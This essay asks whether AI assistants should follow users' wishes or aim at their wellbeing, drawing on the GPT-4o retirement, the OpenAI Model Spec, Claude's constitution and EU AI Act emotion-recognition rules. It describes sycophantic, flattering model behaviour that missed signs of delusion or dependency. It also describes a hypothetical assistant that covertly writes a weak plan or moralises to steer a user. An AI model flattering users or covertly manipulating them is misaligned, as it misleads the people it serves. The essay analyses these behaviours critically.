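A trial with 39,000 people per version could show which version of an assistant leaves its users less lonely, but only if someone chose to measure loneliness. Someone would also have to decide what to do if the lonelier group saved more time and preferred its version. Developers could decide by following what users say they want, or by aiming for what would benefit users whether or not they approve of it.

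### The case for following users' wishes

Users know far more about their own lives than an assistant does. The caterer knows how she feels on Sunday evenings before work, how she copes with debt and whether her brother would lend her money, while the assistant has only a few pages of text. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who overrule someone's judgement about her own affairs have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit her. A developer has to rely on such presumptions for every user at once, so an overcautious assistant can discourage people like the caterer everywhere, whereas an overcautious bank manager discourages a few dozen businesses.

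Developers have no special authority on what makes a life good. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own. It argues that if it trained them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It also doesn't expect more capable models to remove the problem, because intelligence alone doesn't settle how to trade one value against another.

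Overriding users' wishes would also be paternalistic, because it would interfere with their choices for their own good without their consent. Even if the developer is right, the user loses a decision that was hers to make. She may also resist, since heavy-handed guidance tends to provoke people, as Anderson and colleagues note. Mill allowed an exception when a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. A passer-by may then seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, Mill thought the passer-by should warn him and let him choose.

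An assistant nearly always has time to warn the user. The frank assistant told the caterer about the late payments and left her free to resign the next morning, so it didn't interfere with her choice. It would have been paternalistic to write her a deliberately weak business plan in the hope that she would give up. Concern about paternalism is therefore a strong reason not to override or deceive users, but it gives developers no reason to build assistants that tell users only what they like to hear.

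### The case for aiming past them

An assistant partly shapes its users' approval, so a developer who treats that approval as an independent judgment is partly measuring its own influence.

People also want more than comfort from advisers. Anderson and colleagues point out that a good therapist doesn't accept every story a client tells, and a good mentor doesn't praise every idea. A woman who shows a friend her business plan usually wants the friend to find the mistakes, though she will enjoy the conversation less if there are any. A developer who trains an assistant on how much she enjoyed the conversation is ignoring what she wanted from it.

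Users give conflicting signals, which weakens the charge that training for more than approval is paternalistic. They tap hearts, come back, state goals and complain, and a developer has to choose which of these to train on. Training for more than approval can simply mean giving more weight to the goals a user stated.

A user's wish shouldn't be dismissed just because an assistant influenced it, since schools, friends and books also shape what people want. A company that gets used to discounting its users' approval may also find it convenient to discount their complaints.

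### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), it restored the model for paying subscribers because of strong pushback from users, some of whom had become attached to its people-pleasing style. Days before the removal, OpenAI had admitted in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had in rare cases failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

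OpenAI (2026) explained the reversal when it announced the model's second retirement in January. Some subscribers had said they needed more time to move work such as brainstorming, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI said it had since improved the personality of its newer models and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

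OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model* describes users mourning the model despite concerns that it was dangerously sycophantic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had begun building their own versions.

The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people wanted GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. If 5% of users had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

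OpenAI said that retiring old models such as GPT-4o lets it concentrate on the ones most people use, and in the same announcement it promised to treat adults like adults. It therefore presented the retirement as a product decision, not as a judgement that GPT-4o was bad for users. Respecting users' wishes doesn't require a company to run an old model for ever, but those wishes still matter as evidence about what to put in the next one.

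Suppose a user still wants GPT-4o in February, six months after first losing it. Her wish has lasted, and she has tried the replacement, so she is comparing two models she has used. Someone who favours following users' wishes should take this as good evidence that the new model lacks something she values. But if she misses GPT-4o because it agreed with whatever she said, they have to either favour supplying that too or explain why this wish doesn't count.

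Anyone who favours training a model for something beyond what users want has to show that something is wrong with a particular user's reliance on it, not just that the user is attached. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's report, a psychologist explains that "feel-good hormones" make it hard to let go, but that could be equally true of a friend who moves abroad. A novelist who liked GPT-4o's plot ideas has lost a useful tool if the newer models' ideas are worse. But a man who spent his nights with it while it assured him that his family had never understood him may be better off without it, even if his grief is sincere.

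We can't tell these two users apart by their grief. Kirk and colleagues' trial showed that people can grow sadder about losing a chatbot even as they find it less engaging. It would be more informative to ask both users again after they have lived without the model for several months. If the man is seeing more of his family and feels relieved, his earlier wish was a poor guide to his interests. If the novelist has tried several newer models and still misses the old one, her wish deserves more weight.

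OpenAI's warmth controls are a reasonable compromise if a developer can make a model warmer without making it agree with users more. Kirk and colleagues found that steering a model to be warmer made it much more sycophantic, so a company that offers such a control should check whether the model, at its warmest setting, still corrects users who are wrong.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they aim for

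In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent than about whether users leave "having done what you came for". The company also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. These measures can conflict, since a person whose problem is solved may have no reason to return. The first measure also depends on why the user came, so if Ruth wants a message to her sister and gets one, she has done what she came for.

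OpenAI set a different standard for personal dilemmas. If a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should help her think it through rather than give her an answer. OpenAI also proposed to judge ChatGPT by whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to it for support. That test replaces the user's judgement with a relative's, and the caterer's relatives might be reassured only by an assistant that told her to keep her job.

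*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic published in January 2026 to set out its aims for Claude, asks the model to consider what users request, the goals behind the request and their unstated standards, along with their right to run their own lives and their long-term flourishing. Acceptable reliance, it says, is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but if she has said she wants to improve, finished code may not serve her. If a person depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having other support.

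The constitution criticises moralising and condescension as much as flattery. Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to be open about any part of a task it won't do properly, which would rule out the deliberately weak business plan.

OpenAI has since moved closer to this position. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five main values of the October 2026 version. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

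*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a passage that describes both dangers in this dispute. A model that optimises for immediate approval is least useful when users haven't foreseen something, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines their agency. According to the passage, GPT should instead consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. It can suggest to a user that she may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

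| Statement | What it aims for | What this suggests when Ruth next asks for a message to her sister |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | She does what she came for and finds it worth returning | Write the message |
| Claude's constitution, January 2026 | Reliance she would endorse on reflection | Write it, but encourage her to try first if she seems to want to manage alone |
| Model Spec, October 2026 | What she intends, including how she might see it after some thought | Mention how often she now asks, then write it if she still wants it |

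The two later documents both use something close to reflective endorsement and leave the final decision to the user. They give less guidance on how hard an assistant should push. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Ruth's case is difficult because an assistant could mention her growing reliance after ten messages or after a hundred, and would have to decide whether to raise it again after she had said she didn't mind.

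### From a written principle to a reward

A principle affects training only when something turns it into examples or scores. A developer can use a grader, like the AI evaluator in Constitutional AI, to score replies against the principle. These scores can replace or supplement users' ratings.

Suppose again that 60% of users approve of the flattering reply to the caterer and 50% approve of the frank one. A grader that estimates which reply she would endorse on reflection gives the flattering one 0.3 and the frank one 0.9. If the grader's score has weight w and the approval rate has weight 1 − w, the frank reply earns more when

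0.6w > 0.1(1 − w)

This is true whenever w is more than one seventh, so even a small weight on the principle corrects the bias. If the grader scored the replies only 0.05 apart, w would have to be more than two thirds.

The correction is only as good as the grader's judgement, and the grader has little information about the user. OpenAI acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation. Suppose that 70% of people who send a particular request for code want only the code, while 30% would on reflection prefer a lesson. A grader that always rewards finished code is wrong about three users in ten. If the two groups send identical messages, better reasoning wouldn't help the grader distinguish them. The assistant could ask users which they want, but Askell and Carlsmith also warn against asking more questions than a simple task needs.

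Written principles have a clear advantage over measured signals because people can read them and object. A reward model trained on a million heart reactions also embodies a view of what is good for users, but nobody can look it up. However, most of the people who write the principles work for the developers. Askell wrote most of Claude's constitution. At OpenAI, dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The company has changed it in response to public feedback, but users don't vote on it.

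Models also don't always follow the principles. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The tests cover much more than personal advice, and the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained GPT-4o, so the gap doesn't show that the newer model is better for its users. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when OpenAI published the October 2026 version, it said its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

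### A mode that users choose

Anderson and colleagues propose letting users decide how much guidance they get. Every provider would offer at least one optional mode that it trains and tests for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose between a *concierge*, which does what they ask; a *collaborator*, which thinks the problem through with them; and a *coach*, which challenges them when it matters.

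When the assistant disagrees, it would briefly explain why, using the user's own goals or the evidence. For example, a coach might remind the caterer that she wanted to keep six months of rent in reserve, and show her that her plan would spend that reserve by June. She could then reject the advice, change the goal or switch to another role.

In this mode, the assistant would also look for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or dependence on it for ordinary decisions. It would respond gently at first, perhaps by pointing out the pattern and asking whether the user wanted it to play a different role, and would suggest outside help only in more serious cases. Providers would publish what each mode optimises for and repeat their wellbeing tests after major updates.

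A developer can learn things from a user's choice of role that ratings don't show. If Ruth chose a coach on a calm afternoon, she would be saying how she wants the assistant to treat her on bad evenings, even when she would rate the coach poorly. Her choice would be close to what Frankfurt described as a desire about desires.

But because she can override the coach, the choice is easy to undo. At eleven at night, with an awkward message to answer, she could switch to the concierge in seconds. The company could let her decide in advance that switching takes a day. This would be less paternalistic than a restriction the company imposed, because she would have chosen it herself. She should still be able to switch immediately in an emergency.

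### Objections to the mode

Anderson and colleagues answer four objections. One is that training on preferences produces assistants most people like, while a wellbeing objective would make them intrusive and preachy. They reply that the ordinary default would remain, and nobody would have to use the new mode. This answers the objection, but the people who would benefit most from a coach may never choose one. When Ibrahim and colleagues offered participants a choice of styles, most chose the sycophantic one. Anyone who stayed with the default would still have an assistant trained largely to please them.

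A second objection is that developers don't need to change training because they can add roles and reminders to the product instead. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval would keep undermining these additions, and that commercial pressure would gradually weaken them. This is plausible, but they report no experiment that tests it. A developer could instruct one model to act as a coach and train another for the role, then compare how often each maintains a correct warning after the user objects three times.

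Critics also say that optimising for wellbeing always imposes somebody's values. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the role, see the reasons for any pushback and be able to reverse the choice. They concede that defaults, labels and interface design could still steer people, and want auditors to check these too. Their answer deals with most of the worry about coercion, partly because the role is more like that of a therapist or mentor, whom an adult can choose and leave, than that of a parent who refuses a child candy, which is their other comparison.

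The answer is weaker on values. A user who picks "coach" hasn't chosen among less regret, more progress towards her goals and better relationships, which Anderson and colleagues list as possible training targets. If a coach trained to minimise regret talked the caterer out of a risk she would have been proud to take, she might not be able to tell from its stated reasons how heavily it weighed regret. Publishing what the mode optimises for would help, particularly if users could change how much each outcome counts.

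The remaining objection is that long-term outcomes are too noisy and too private to measure. Collecting little data, and only from volunteers, addresses the privacy concern well for a survey sent three weeks after a conversation. It works less well for Anderson and colleagues' own proposal to monitor distress and lost sleep, because the assistant would need to keep a record of how someone had felt over months.

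### Privacy, consent and the law

The European Union's AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions since February 2025, as the European Commission explains in *AI Act*. The law firm CMS notes exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but says the ban forbids a call centre from using webcams and voice recognition to track employees' anger.

The ban applies only to systems that use biometric data, which come from a person's body or behaviour, including the face and voice, as another law firm, Freshfields, points out. The Commission's guidelines therefore exclude emotions inferred from written text, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. They cover emotions inferred from keystrokes, as HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports. So the ban stops the caterer's employer from using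 software to detect anger in the rhythm of her typing, but not in what she writes.

Elsewhere the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, which brings duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council approved changes to the Act that moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The Act's transparency duties, which include telling people when an emotion recognition system is analysing them, took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned.

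The Act's definition of emotion recognition also depends on biometric data, so these duties don't cover an assistant that infers a user's mood only from what she types. This is a large gap, since chatbots have mostly text to work with, and a message can reveal more about someone's mood than a facial expression. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities could still limit what a developer does with an inferred mood. EU data protection law also covers personal data in text and is stricter about health data, so a developer that infers depression from a user's messages may well need her explicit consent.

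Agreeing to chat with an assistant doesn't mean agreeing to let it score your feelings. A user might be happy for the assistant to use her mood to adjust its next reply, but not for the developer to train future models on it, so a developer should ask about these separately. Training is harder to reverse, because deleting her messages doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. She also can't consent for other people. If she pastes in her sister's replies, the assistant can infer how her sister feels too.

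Consent means little if refusing is hard. If a developer made mood tracking a condition of using the assistant, Ruth would probably agree, because she no longer trusts herself to write to her sister without the assistant's help.
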